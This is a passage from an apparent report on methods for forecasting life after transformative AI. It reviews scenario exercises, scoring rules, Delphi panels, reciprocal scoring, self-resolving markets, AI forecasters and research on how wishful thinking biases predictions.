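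Open-minded experts who specialised in the topic made the largest errors, even though Tetlock's main finding was that open-minded experts forecast better than those who rely on one big theory. The open-minded specialists probably knew enough to imagine every scenario in detail and were willing to take each one seriously. Experts with a single theory dismissed the stranger scenarios, and so avoided the mistake.

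The exercise also made forecasts less accurate, since the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the probabilities that summed to 158%, which are wrong whatever happens. The accuracy result comes from only two topics, and the experts' forecasts would have looked better if Canada had broken up. Forecasters can scale their probabilities afterwards so that they sum to 100%, but this won't show which ones they had inflated most.

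Readers of AI scenarios can make the same mistake. Someone who reads the Centre's five stories and gives each about a 30% chance has assigned a total of 150%, before counting any futures the Centre didn't describe. Reading only one story is no safer, because the reader then has no alternatives in mind.

### Whether scenarios help people prepare

Many scenario writers would say they write to bring hidden disagreements into the open and to get people to prepare responses in advance, not to predict accurately. Kokotajlo and colleagues do want *AI 2027* to be accurate, but they also value it for these other purposes. They say that writing a complete scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and they planned to give prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

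Plan A has brought out at least one useful disagreement. Csaba Tóth, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, asks why the US government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario. Tóth argues that it has the legal power and strong political motives to do so, and doubts that a deal with China could work while private companies own the technology. A policy paper that only called for international cooperation might not have provoked such a specific objection. There is much less evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions than that they reveal disagreements.

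fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reviews more than 100 books and articles on methods for anticipating events. It finds robust evidence that statistical prediction works and that training makes people better forecasters. It finds little evidence for "foresight", which means looking for early signs of change and working through scenarios based on them. People who run foresight exercises mostly count their publications and ask participants whether they were satisfied.

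In one study from the review, researchers judged how much foresight each of 70 firms needed and practised in 2008, then looked at its profits in 2015. Firms that practised as much as they needed had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 10% for firms that practised one level too little or too much. Scenarios may have helped, but well-run firms might be better both at judging how much planning they need and at making money. Another team surveyed 66 large firms and found that those that practised foresight were more likely to use it in their strategy, which fp21 points out is circular.

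Studies of individual scenario exercises are mostly discouraging. Participants in a workshop in Mali imagined local farming 15 years ahead. A year later, 92% agreed the workshop had helped them build relationships and 62% said it had changed their behaviour, but the researchers found no obvious change in policy. In New Zealand, people who had taken part in a 1997 exercise on the health system said 20 years later that everyone had soon forgotten the scenarios. Researchers who studied exercises by Dutch provinces and towns struggled to link the exercises to any later policy.

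The US Coast Guard is the best example of scenario exercises proving useful. It began running them in 1998, and more than 1,000 of its staff have taken part. A 2021 review reports that some of the planning from 1998 allowed the Coast Guard to adapt rapidly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But this is a single case, and nobody can observe how the Coast Guard would have coped without the exercise.

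Scenarios seem to change people's opinions. In workshops on infrastructure, participants changed their minds about investments depending on how useful those investments were in the scenario they worked through. This shows that scenarios are persuasive, but not that they improve judgment, since a different scenario would have led the same people to different opinions. Another study comes closer to showing a benefit, finding that decision-makers were more likely to avoid the worst outcomes when analysts emphasised worst-case scenarios than when they emphasised the most likely ones. This is an advantage only if the risk justifies the precautions.

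fp21 describes the state of the evidence as a yellow light, not a red one, because the field has shown so little interest in testing itself. It also finds that accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to better policy. After a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored, researchers found virtually no evidence that analysts had used even the best forecasts in their reports. So the comparison with forecasting is less one-sided than it first appears. Forecasters can show that their methods improve accuracy, but neither group can show much effect on decisions.

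Scenarios also take time to produce. A foresight study of a complex issue can take two to twelve months, according to the Canadian government's foresight centre. The Centre for Future Generations took about eight months, and had to revise its scenarios during that time as Chinese developers released competitive models.

Analysts can also use scenarios without first deciding which ones are likely. In robust decision making, a method that scientists at RAND developed, they test a policy in many possible futures and look for those in which it fails. An early study of greenhouse gases combined 30 inputs into 1,611 futures and found that a carbon tax was worthwhile in all of them. Subsidies for low-carbon technology were worthwhile except in futures where climate change did little damage and the technology spread easily. Officials with different expectations could therefore agree on the tax, and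 before deciding on the subsidy they could focus their debate on how much damage climate change would do and how easily the technology would spread.

Someone could test a citizens' dividend in the same way, using the eleven combinations in the income grid. A dividend funded by a tax on machines would probably add little where most households already live on their investments. It might fail where a few families own the machines and can move them abroad. An official could learn from this that the tax needs an international agreement, without believing any of the eleven stories.

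## Putting probabilities on questions that cannot be checked in time

An official deciding whether to set up a citizens' dividend may want to know how likely machines are to replace most workers. Forecasters can give useful probabilities for events a few months away because they have clear questions, a scoring rule that rewards honesty, and feedback.

"Will AI take most jobs?" is too vague a question, because people could disagree about whether it had happened. A much clearer one is "Will fewer than 40% of American adults be in the labour force in 2040, according to official statistics?" Forecasters can write such questions about 2060 too, although a society that had changed enough might stop publishing the statistics or redefine "labour force".

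The Brier score, which Tetlock used for geopolitical forecasts, rewards honesty because it squares the gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Her expected score is lowest if she says 70%, at 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Saying either 90% or 50% would raise it to 0.25. A rule based on the plain gap would reward exaggeration, because she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Betting profits measure accuracy less directly because, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, they also depend on the size and timing of the bets and on the trader's appetite for risk.

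Weather forecasts and the odds that gamblers set on racehorses are very accurate. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022) attributes this to fairly predictable tasks and constant feedback. Without these conditions, people tend to be overconfident. The ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer typically contain it half the time or less.

Useful feedback also takes many results. If events have a true chance of 70%, someone who says 60% scores only 0.01 worse on average than someone who says 70%. That gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions, but society will cross the threshold once, or perhaps in a few stages.

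Forecasters can write fairly clear questions about life after transformative AI, but they have no outcomes for calculating a Brier score and no feedback to learn from. In theory, the score still rewards honesty if there is only a small chance that anyone will check, because a low chance shrinks the expected reward without changing the best answer. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a worse problem, in which some outcomes make the reward worthless. When a firm can pay an adviser only if it survives, the adviser does best to report no risk of bankruptcy. Similarly, someone who can collect a prize in 2060 only if humans still control their money has no reason to report a risk that they will lose control. The prize would also matter little to someone who already received a million dollars a year.

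### Conditions and early indicators

One substitute is the conditional forecast, which organisers can score only if its condition comes true. In a betting market, they refund all stakes if it doesn't. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) explains that traders have a reason to be careful as long as the condition might still occur. But if the condition has only a 5% chance, their research will earn them nothing 19 times out of 20.

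In the 2026 survey, economists made forecasts under each of three scenarios for AI progress. At most one scenario can come true, so at least two-thirds of these conditional forecasts can never be tested, and some of the rest are about 2050. If nearly all economists share a mistaken belief about how AI affects wages, their conditional forecasts will agree, and the mistake could go unnoticed for decades.

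Pairs of conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a government that requires masks during a pandemic. A forecaster might expect more deaths with the rule than without it, even if she is sure that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to adopt the rule when many people are dying. Similarly, forecasters might expect more poverty in countries that adopt a citizens' dividend because mass unemployment led those countries to adopt it.

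Karger and colleagues' remedy is to ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This question is about what the policy would cause, but the answer is even harder to check, because nobody can observe the same country both with and without the policy.

A tree of near-term indicators breaks a distant question into branches that depend on earlier events. Suppose a panel gives a 30% chance that wages will be less than a tenth of US national income in 2060. The panel then looks for events before 2030 that would change this forecast, such as law firms halving their hiring while handling more cases. It gives that event a 20% chance, and says it would raise the 2060 forecast to 60% if the event happened and lower it to 22.5% otherwise. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.3.

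The panel can also calculate how useful the indicator is. If its probabilities are right, its expected Brier score on the 2060 question is 0.21 now and will be about 0.19 once it knows what law firms did. A more dramatic event may be less useful. If hospitals that run without staff have a 1% chance of appearing by 2030 and would raise the forecast to 90%, learning whether they appear improves the expected score by less than 0.004.

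By 2030 the panel can check its 20% forecast for the event, but not its judgment that the event should raise the distant forecast to 60%. If everyone is wrong about that link, new evidence will move all their forecasts in the wrong direction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest rewarding top forecasters for predicting one another's views on how informative a question is. They accept that the gains in information may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

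Governments could use indicators without calculating a whole tree. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers for reconsidering plans. For example, officials should rethink long timelines if AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. The second trigger needs a precise definition. Going by OpenAI's figure of 46% for tasks of two to four hours, the trigger might seem close, but the figure for longer tasks could be very different.

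### Delphi studies

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously and usually explain their reasons in writing. A facilitator sends everyone the group's answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their own answers. After two or three rounds, or once the answers stop changing much, the facilitator takes the mean or median. Seniority is a poor guide to accuracy, and anonymity prevents senior people from dominating the discussion.

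*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes an experiment by Graefe and Armstrong, who compared four ways of combining judgments among 227 people. Delphi groups reduced the average error of their members' first estimates by 3.6 on the study's scale, compared with 3.1 for groups that combined private estimates with a structured meeting and 3.05 for prediction markets. The differences between these three methods were not statistically significant. The questions had known answers, so the experiment did not test the methods on forecasts that cannot be checked in time.

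Feedback between rounds can help when an expert has misread the question or knows a fact the others don't, but it can't supply information the whole panel lacks. If every expert expects human workers to remain essential, further rounds may only make their estimates more similar. If they also hope this is true, we have even less reason to expect more rounds to correct the belief.

Organisers can reduce the pressure to agree by asking for objections. In another experiment, researchers had some groups practise reaching a consensus and others practise debating, then asked them to choose the best job candidate. Before discussion, 11% of members in both kinds of group picked the right candidate. Afterwards, 67% did in the groups that had practised debating, compared with 22% in those that had practised reaching a consensus. A Delphi facilitator who treats convergence as success could therefore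 be encouraging participants to seek agreement when debate would serve them better.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with the judgment of other skilled forecasters. The organiser divides people with good records into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Everyone submits a forecast, and each person's reward depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If each team expects the other to look hard for the truth, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

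But people can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A guess of zero takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. If the three win a prize only when their answers all match, they can win by agreeing on any of these numbers. But if they know that one of them always does the careful work, the other two should do it as well.

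Rewards for agreement can also discourage people from using what they alone know. Lehmann describes a game in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will probably write "lynx", because the other player may not know the species. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team wouldn't help if all 50 people searched in the same places.

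In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19, all with answers due within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on actual outcomes, the second for prizes based on how well they matched a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third entered a prize draw regardless of accuracy. On a standardised scale where lower is better, their median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Reciprocal scoring did almost exactly as well as ordinary scoring on people's central estimates, but slightly worse when the researchers also counted the ranges around them.

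This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the experiment had participants predict the answers of a panel whose members were competing to match real outcomes, rather than having two teams predict each other. The result therefore shows that people forecast well when a trusted panel judges them, but not that two panels can keep each other honest when neither will ever learn the answer.

In August 2020, the researchers had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimate American COVID-19 deaths with and without each of 13 policies or policy packages. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later studies supported some of the rankings, such as the small benefit of banning large gatherings, but gave weaker support to the stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

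Their forecasts of total deaths were far too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but there were nearly 317,000 deaths in the first nine months. Independent teams can agree closely and still be wrong, especially if they rely on the same published models and news.

Reciprocal scoring can also penalise a person who notices a shared error. Suppose she thinks an event is 60% likely but expects the other team to say 20%. If the penalty is the squared difference between the two forecasts, she expects a penalty of (0.6 − 0.2)², or 0.16, for answering honestly and none for saying 20%. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though usually not something very different.

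### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay participants without knowing the true outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the true outcome, and earlier participants earn more the further they moved the market towards it.

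Let *q*₀ be the previous forecast, *q* the new one and *r* the forecast when the market closes. The payment is proportional to *r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)]. Someone who raises the forecast from 30% to 50% earns 0.17 if the market closes at 60%, but loses 0.08 if it closes at 30%.

The last few participants receive a flat fee, because otherwise people could profit by misleading whoever comes next. For example, someone who privately believes 49% might report 99%. If the next person has little evidence of her own, she will trust that report and also say about 99%, and participants earn more for agreeing near certainty than near 50%. If the judge comes much later, other people's evidence should outweigh the false report. An organiser who wants an average of 20 scored participants and five on flat fees would set the chance of closing after each forecast at 1 in 25.

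Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Everyone ignoring their evidence and repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but it pays almost nobody anything. The proof assumes that participants are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises concerns about two further assumptions, that traders don't care about the outcome and that their forecasts don't affect it. Both are doubtful for AI. It also notes that the last trader has a lot of power.

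A mistaken starting belief that everyone shares can make the result wrong even if everyone is honest. Suppose the evidence is nine times as likely if an event will happen as if it won't. People who start at 10% should end at 50%. If everyone wrongly starts at 1%, the same evidence takes them only to about 8%. The final forecaster will then reward the others for agreeing with her.

The experimental evidence mostly concerns a simpler design, in which the market settles bets at its own price, at a time traders don't know in advance. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams thought traders might bet on the question as written, because it was the one thing they could all expect the others to notice. In their test with six people, trading was very similar to trading in ordinary markets, but the group was too small for statistical conclusions. A later comparative study, *Self-resolving information markets*, found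 that the two kinds of market were almost equally accurate on average. Srinivasan and colleagues tested their design only mathematically and called for experiments. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and found too little good evidence to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business. Many of the methods are so complicated that participants don't understand what earns them money.

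### Making the numbers add up

Organisers can find some mistakes without waiting for an outcome or consulting other forecasters. Suppose someone gives these probabilities for the main source of American household income in 2060: public payments 0.6, investments 0.5 and wages 0.4. If exactly one of these must be the main source, the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.5. Subtracting a third of the 0.5 excess from each gives 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23 after rounding.

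Subtracting an equal share of the excess from each number changes the numbers as little as possible, measured by the sum of the squared changes. Dividing each number by the total instead gives 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. Subtraction can push a number below zero. With 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, subtracting 0.2 from each would leave the last at −0.1. The closest valid set in that case is 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

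This repair improves the total Brier score over the three outcomes by (1.5 − 1)²/3, or about 0.083, whichever outcome occurs. If public payments turn out to be the main source, the score falls from 0.57 to about 0.49. If wages do, it falls from 0.97 to 0.89.

Other rules of probability allow more checks. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2040 than by 2050, and, as with detailed scenarios, two events together can't be more likely than either alone. If a panel forecasts wages under slow, moderate and rapid progress, its overall average forecast should equal the average of those three, weighted by the probability it gives each scenario. If it doesn't, the panel has made a mistake, though the check doesn't show where.

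In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested such repairs on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a man from an invented region with four tribes and estimated the chance that he belonged to each. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The researchers calculated the correct answers as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

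Half the analysts had just trained in the "analysis of competing hypotheses", a technique that intelligence agencies widely recommend, and the other half used whatever method they liked. The technique involves listing every hypothesis, rating how well each piece of evidence fits each one and favouring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. One flaw is that the final tally leaves out evidence in a hypothesis's favour.

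The technique didn't make the analysts' probabilities more accurate, although the trained analysts were much better at judging which evidence was useful. The trained group's probabilities were off by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.21 for the others, but this difference could have been due to chance. The four probabilities added up to far more than 100%, on average 177% for the trained analysts and 154% for the rest. The probabilities from Tetlock's experts added up to a similar 158% after they imagined futures for Canada. But when the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two answers added up to nearly 100%.

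| Judgments | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Analysts' original answers | 0.23 |
| Each analyst's answers after repair | 0.15 |
| Average of all 50 analysts' repaired answers | 0.09 |

Repairing the probabilities cut the error by 35%, and averaging them as well brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came with groups of only three. But averaging reduced the error of random answers by about as much, because it pulled all four probabilities towards 25%. Someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have had an error of 0.135, slightly better than the typical analyst after repair. Still, the analysts did have some real information, because averaging their answers improved the ranking of the tribes from most to least likely, which did not happen with random answers.

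The experiment used one problem, and the analysts had all the evidence they needed to solve it. A panel asked about income in 2060 must also work out what evidence matters, and making its probabilities coherent won't reveal evidence it has missed. Coherent probabilities can be very wrong. A forecast that gives public payments 98%, investments 1% and wages 1% is coherent, but if wages turn out to be the main source of income, it scores 1.94, twice as bad as the incoherent forecast that began with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

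### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer far more questions than a human panel, so researchers can measure their accuracy quickly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions from news articles and company forecasts. The questions covered subjects such as court cases, diplomacy and hurricanes, and had deadlines before the end of 2025. Other agents gathered evidence in October 2025, and language models used it to estimate probabilities.

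Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, where lower is better. About 29% of the events happened, so giving every event a 29% chance would have scored about 0.21. All three models beat that score, and the more capable ones did better. Breaking questions into parts improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132 on one set of questions.

Bosse and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models with suitable tools approached or matched human forecasters. But the scores in their own study can't be compared with superforecasters' scores on other questions, because easy questions, such as Tetlock's on nuclear weapons, produce low (good) scores. For a fair comparison, the models and the best humans would have to answer the same questions at the same time.

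The questions also covered only about the ten weeks after the agents gathered their evidence, when courts and governments worked much as usual. A model can learn a lot from past court cases about how the next one will end, but no past society has had machines do nearly all its work. A model's scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence of how well it would forecast wages in 2060.

AI forecasters would make some of the methods described here easier to run. An organiser could ask a model a thousand related questions to check whether its answers are coherent, or have hundreds of copies predict one another's forecasts. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro to determine how their questions had turned out. A human expert who checked 100 of the questions found three that nobody could properly answer,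 mostly because the official source had never published the necessary data. On their own, the three agents would not have discarded any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the source was allowed.

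## How preferences distort forecasts

Forecasters who are coherent and agree with one another can still share a mistake, and a shared hope could be the cause. People often expect the outcome they want. In 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the American presidential election, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl, in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), cite many results like this but argue that they don't establish desirability bias, the effect most people take for granted, in which wanting an outcome makes it seem more likely. A voter who thinks a candidate is competent may both like the candidate and expect a victory, and some voters switch to whoever seems to be winning.

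To show that wanting an outcome makes people expect it more, researchers have to change what people want and keep everything else the same. Krizan and Windschitl searched for experiments that did this with outcomes participants couldn't influence, and found only 17 reports.

### Naming an outcome and giving its probability

In the most common experiment, participants learn how many cards in a deck are marked and whether drawing a marked card would win or lose them money. They then predict whether the next card will be marked. In an early version with children, one card in ten showed a picture. Almost half the children expected to draw a picture when it would earn them a point, and none did when it would make them lose a point. Adults showed a much smaller effect.

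Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of adults and found that the odds of people predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it. For example, if 40% of people would predict drawing a card that loses them money, about 60% would predict drawing one that wins them money. But when people gave a probability or rated their confidence instead, the average effect across nine samples was only 0.01 standard deviations, and about half the effects were in the opposite direction.

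Contests such as darts matches and quizzes are more like real forecasting than card draws are. In these contests, the average effect of preferences on probability estimates was 0.20 standard deviations, or four percentage points if people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. This average is probably a little high, because it leaves out two experiments that found no significant effect but reported too little data to include.

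Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, attribute the difference to "biased guessing". When a prediction feels arbitrary, people guess the outcome they want. Someone who hopes for a blue card and knows that four in ten are blue can predict "blue" without contradicting herself, since blue will come up 40% of the time. If she is asked for the probability of blue instead, the answer is 40%.

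They tested this by asking participants to predict which of two kinds of card would be drawn from a deck. Drawing one kind would win participants a dollar, cost them a dollar or make no difference, whatever they predicted. Each correct prediction earned 25 cents. A computer announced the stakes so that the experimenters wouldn't know them and couldn't drop hints. Other participants answered trivia questions, such as whether a lion or a blue whale makes more noise, with the same stakes attached to one of the two answers. The table shows how often participants predicted the card or chose the answer that carried the stake.

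| Task | Wins $1 | No effect | Costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, first experiment | 69% | 50% | 38% |
| Cards, second experiment | 67% | 54% | 41% |
| Ordinary trivia, second experiment | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| Ordinary trivia, third experiment | 62% | 53% | 53% |
| Extremely hard trivia, third experiment | 48% | 43% | 31% |

The small differences for ordinary trivia could be due to chance. The bias returned when participants had to choose between answers they couldn't tell apart, such as 1667 and 1676 for the year of the first police force in Paris. This fits the guessing account, but the groups were small, with 15 people in each card experiment. In the third experiment, the bias on very hard questions was not significantly larger than on ordinary ones.

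Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, found that the answer format doesn't fully explain the difference. Windschitl and colleagues had earlier attributed it to format, since a prediction offers two options and a probability scale offers many. Park and colleagues assigned 269 students to one of two basketball teams and promised each a candy bar if their team won. The students watched a video that stopped with ten seconds left and the teams one point apart. Of the students asked which team would win, 75% named their own, compared with 49% of those asked which team was *more likely* to win, although both questions offered the same two answers. Park and colleagues suggest that people treat a request for a prediction partly as a request for a hunch.

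Hopeful guessing may not fully explain why people predict what they want. In *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026) had 147 people predict the colour of a square picked at random from a two-coloured grid. Participants needed less evidence to predict a colour they wanted, as hopeful guessing would lead one to expect, but they also tended to read the grid as favouring that colour. *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (2022) reports six studies that found this bias when people's uncertainty came partly from ignorance, as it does with AI, and not only from chance.

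This is a reason to trust a stated probability about a society's future more than a prediction without one. It is also a reason to worry about scenarios, because a writer who chooses one event after another is making a series of predictions. Suppose a story has ten turning points, each equally likely to bring a pleasant or an unpleasant event. A writer without preferences would choose at least seven pleasant events 17% of the time. If hope raises the chance of choosing the pleasant event to 60% at each turning point, that figure rises to 38%.

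### Paying people to be accurate

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, and "Bakers" earned more if it turned out low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy. On a scale from £4,000 to £16,000, Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did. That figure excludes 13 students who admitted to deliberately misreporting their best guess, and including them reduces it to £390. Mayraz assigned the roles at random and both groups saw the same charts, so a difference in wishes is the natural explanation.

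If people hold hopeful beliefs because those beliefs are pleasant, they should give them up when mistakes become expensive. Mayraz set the largest possible bonus at £1, £2 or £5, and the gap between Farmers and Bakers was £298, £569 and £645 respectively. The increase could be due to chance, but the results rule out a bias that shrinks in proportion to the bonus.

The gap was also larger for charts that students found hard to predict (£635, compared with £269 for the easier ones). In Mayraz's model, a hopeful person multiplies the probability of each outcome by *e*^(*ψf*), where *f* is the payoff from that outcome and *ψ* measures the person's optimism, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the unbiased forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the payoff rises by *κ* for each unit of price, the average shifts by *ψκσ*². The bias in the model therefore depends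 on uncertainty but not on the accuracy bonus, and doubling *σ* quadruples it. Suppose a forecaster's hopes shift a forecast of next year's wage share by one percentage point when *σ* is two points. If *σ* is ten points for a forecast of the wage share in 2060, the same hopes would shift that forecast by 25 points.

We shouldn't rely on that extrapolation, partly because the original result has not held up well. In *Farmers and Bakers*, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) ran a modified version online with 181 people and found the reverse. Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than Farmers did. However, participants received a flat $8 and a chance of a $10 prize for accuracy. Their pay seems not to have depended on the price itself, so they may not have cared much whether it rose. In a separate experiment, cattle producers were too optimistic about the prices of bulls, but the bias disappeared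 when they also received measurements of each animal's breeding value.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) suggests that earlier results were mixed because most experiments offered people gains. The researchers ran five experiments with 1,714 participants, who had to identify patterns on a screen. Some patterns meant the participant might get a mild electric shock or lose money. Participants were worse at recognising those patterns, as if they preferred not to see them. When the researchers described the same kind of payment as a gain, the wishful thinking disappeared and participants were slightly pessimistic.

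Engelmann and colleagues also varied the accuracy bonus, in some cases by a factor of 200. In the first three experiments, larger bonuses made people take longer but left them just as biased. In the fourth, participants could look at each pattern for as long as they liked, and a larger bonus reduced the bias among those who used the chance to become more accurate. Rewards therefore seem to help when effort can resolve the uncertainty. Someone forecasting wages in 2060 can read more about automation, but most of the uncertainty will remain.

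### Hopes about the future of society

Delphi studies, in which experts revise anonymous answers after seeing the group's, are closer to the subject than predictions about cards or wheat. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six of them. Participants rated desirable developments as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable developments as less probable. The differences shrank over the rounds but didn't always disappear. By contrast, *Probability and desirability of future developments* (Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues, 2022) found no consistent bias in a large Delphi study that helped the European Union plan its research funding.

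Ecken and colleagues compared desirability with probability, while Cuhls and colleagues counted votes for arguments that a development was desirable and checked whether developments with more of these votes had earlier expected dates. But people may badly want a development, such as a cure for dementia, and still expect it late because it is difficult.

Comparing average forecasts for different developments can also hide bias in individual forecasts. Suppose half a panel wants robot nurses and expects them in 2035, while the other half dreads them and expects them in 2045. If the panel's average forecast for a development nobody cares about is 2040, the two averages will match and the comparison will show no bias, even though preferences have shifted every forecast about nurses by five years.

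The procedure may also affect the bias. Participants in the European study could see one another's arguments, ranked by popularity as the votes came in, and having to think about reasons may have reduced their bias. The order of questions could matter too. In an experiment with baseball fans, *Not by desire alone* found that encouraging people to be consistent increased the bias if they had stated their preference first, but reduced it if they had predicted first. A Delphi questionnaire that asks whether a development is desirable before asking whether it is probable might therefore create some of the bias that researchers later find.

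The difference in measures seems the most likely explanation, so the European result is weak evidence that experts lack the bias. But the six earlier studies don't prove that wishes distorted anyone's judgment either, because governments and companies work towards things people want, which may make those things more likely to happen. Krizan and Windschitl excluded outcomes that participants could influence for much the same reason.

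Scoring forecasts against outcomes can at least show whether the probabilities were too high. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, in which people asked about their own futures. A typical question was whether the asker would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events such as elections. Prices became too high even in markets where the asker never traded, but they were not too high when the question was about something the asker wouldn't want, such as falling ill.

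That looks like wishful thinking on someone else's behalf, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that people who knew the person were more biased than strangers, as they should have been if goodwill were the cause. Traders may instead have been too optimistic because they could read about the plan in the question but not about the person's habits. Much of the eventual correction came from the person's own trades. Someone judging whether a government will introduce a citizens' dividend by 2040 is in a similar position, because the question describes a goal but not how often such goals fail.

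In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no support for the popular theory that AI forecasters expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory is called the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. If it were true, predicted dates should cluster shortly before the predictors' expected deaths. Armstrong and Sotala compared predicted dates with life expectancies in a collection that included 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, and found no such cluster.

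More than a third of the predictions instead put AI between 15 and 25 years away. Nick Bostrom has suggested that two decades suits forecasters because it is soon enough to attract attention but leaves time for the necessary breakthroughs, and because their careers may be over before anyone can hold a wrong prediction against them. The test is evidence against the influence of one particular wish, but other wishes could still affect the forecasts. A 45-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years can still expect to live to see it, and some forecasters would prefer that it not arrive in their lifetimes.

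No study can measure desirability bias in scored forecasts of societies after transformative AI until such a society exists. The experiments suggest that hopes have a small and unreliable effect on the probabilities people state, and a larger effect when people have to name an outcome. But participants in those experiments all answered questions they were given, whereas people who forecast the distant future usually write their own.

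### Questions, assumptions and stories

A hopeful forecaster may ask which diseases AI will cure, while a fearful one may ask who will control the weapons. Both could give well-calibrated answers and still leave their readers with a one-sided view of the future. The choice of question can also affect the probability a forecaster assigns. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people judge a possibility more likely when someone describes it explicitly. Tetlock's experts similarly judged a breakup of Canada more likely after imagining how it might happen.

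Preferences can also affect which assumptions forecasters choose. For example, the gain that Jones and Tonetti calculate from automating all computer work depends heavily on how easily producers can substitute one task for another, which the evidence doesn't settle. An economist could assume that substitution is easy because they hope for abundance, or that it is hard because they find talk of explosive growth embarrassing, and make no arithmetic errors in either case.

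People also tend to check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one. Suppose an analyst who hopes AI will raise wages can model its effect in five reasonable ways, each with a 50% chance of showing a rise. If the results are independent and she tries models until one shows a rise, she will find one 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). In practice the models would share data and assumptions, so the figure would be lower, but still above 50%. She may sincerely believe that she was only correcting mistakes.

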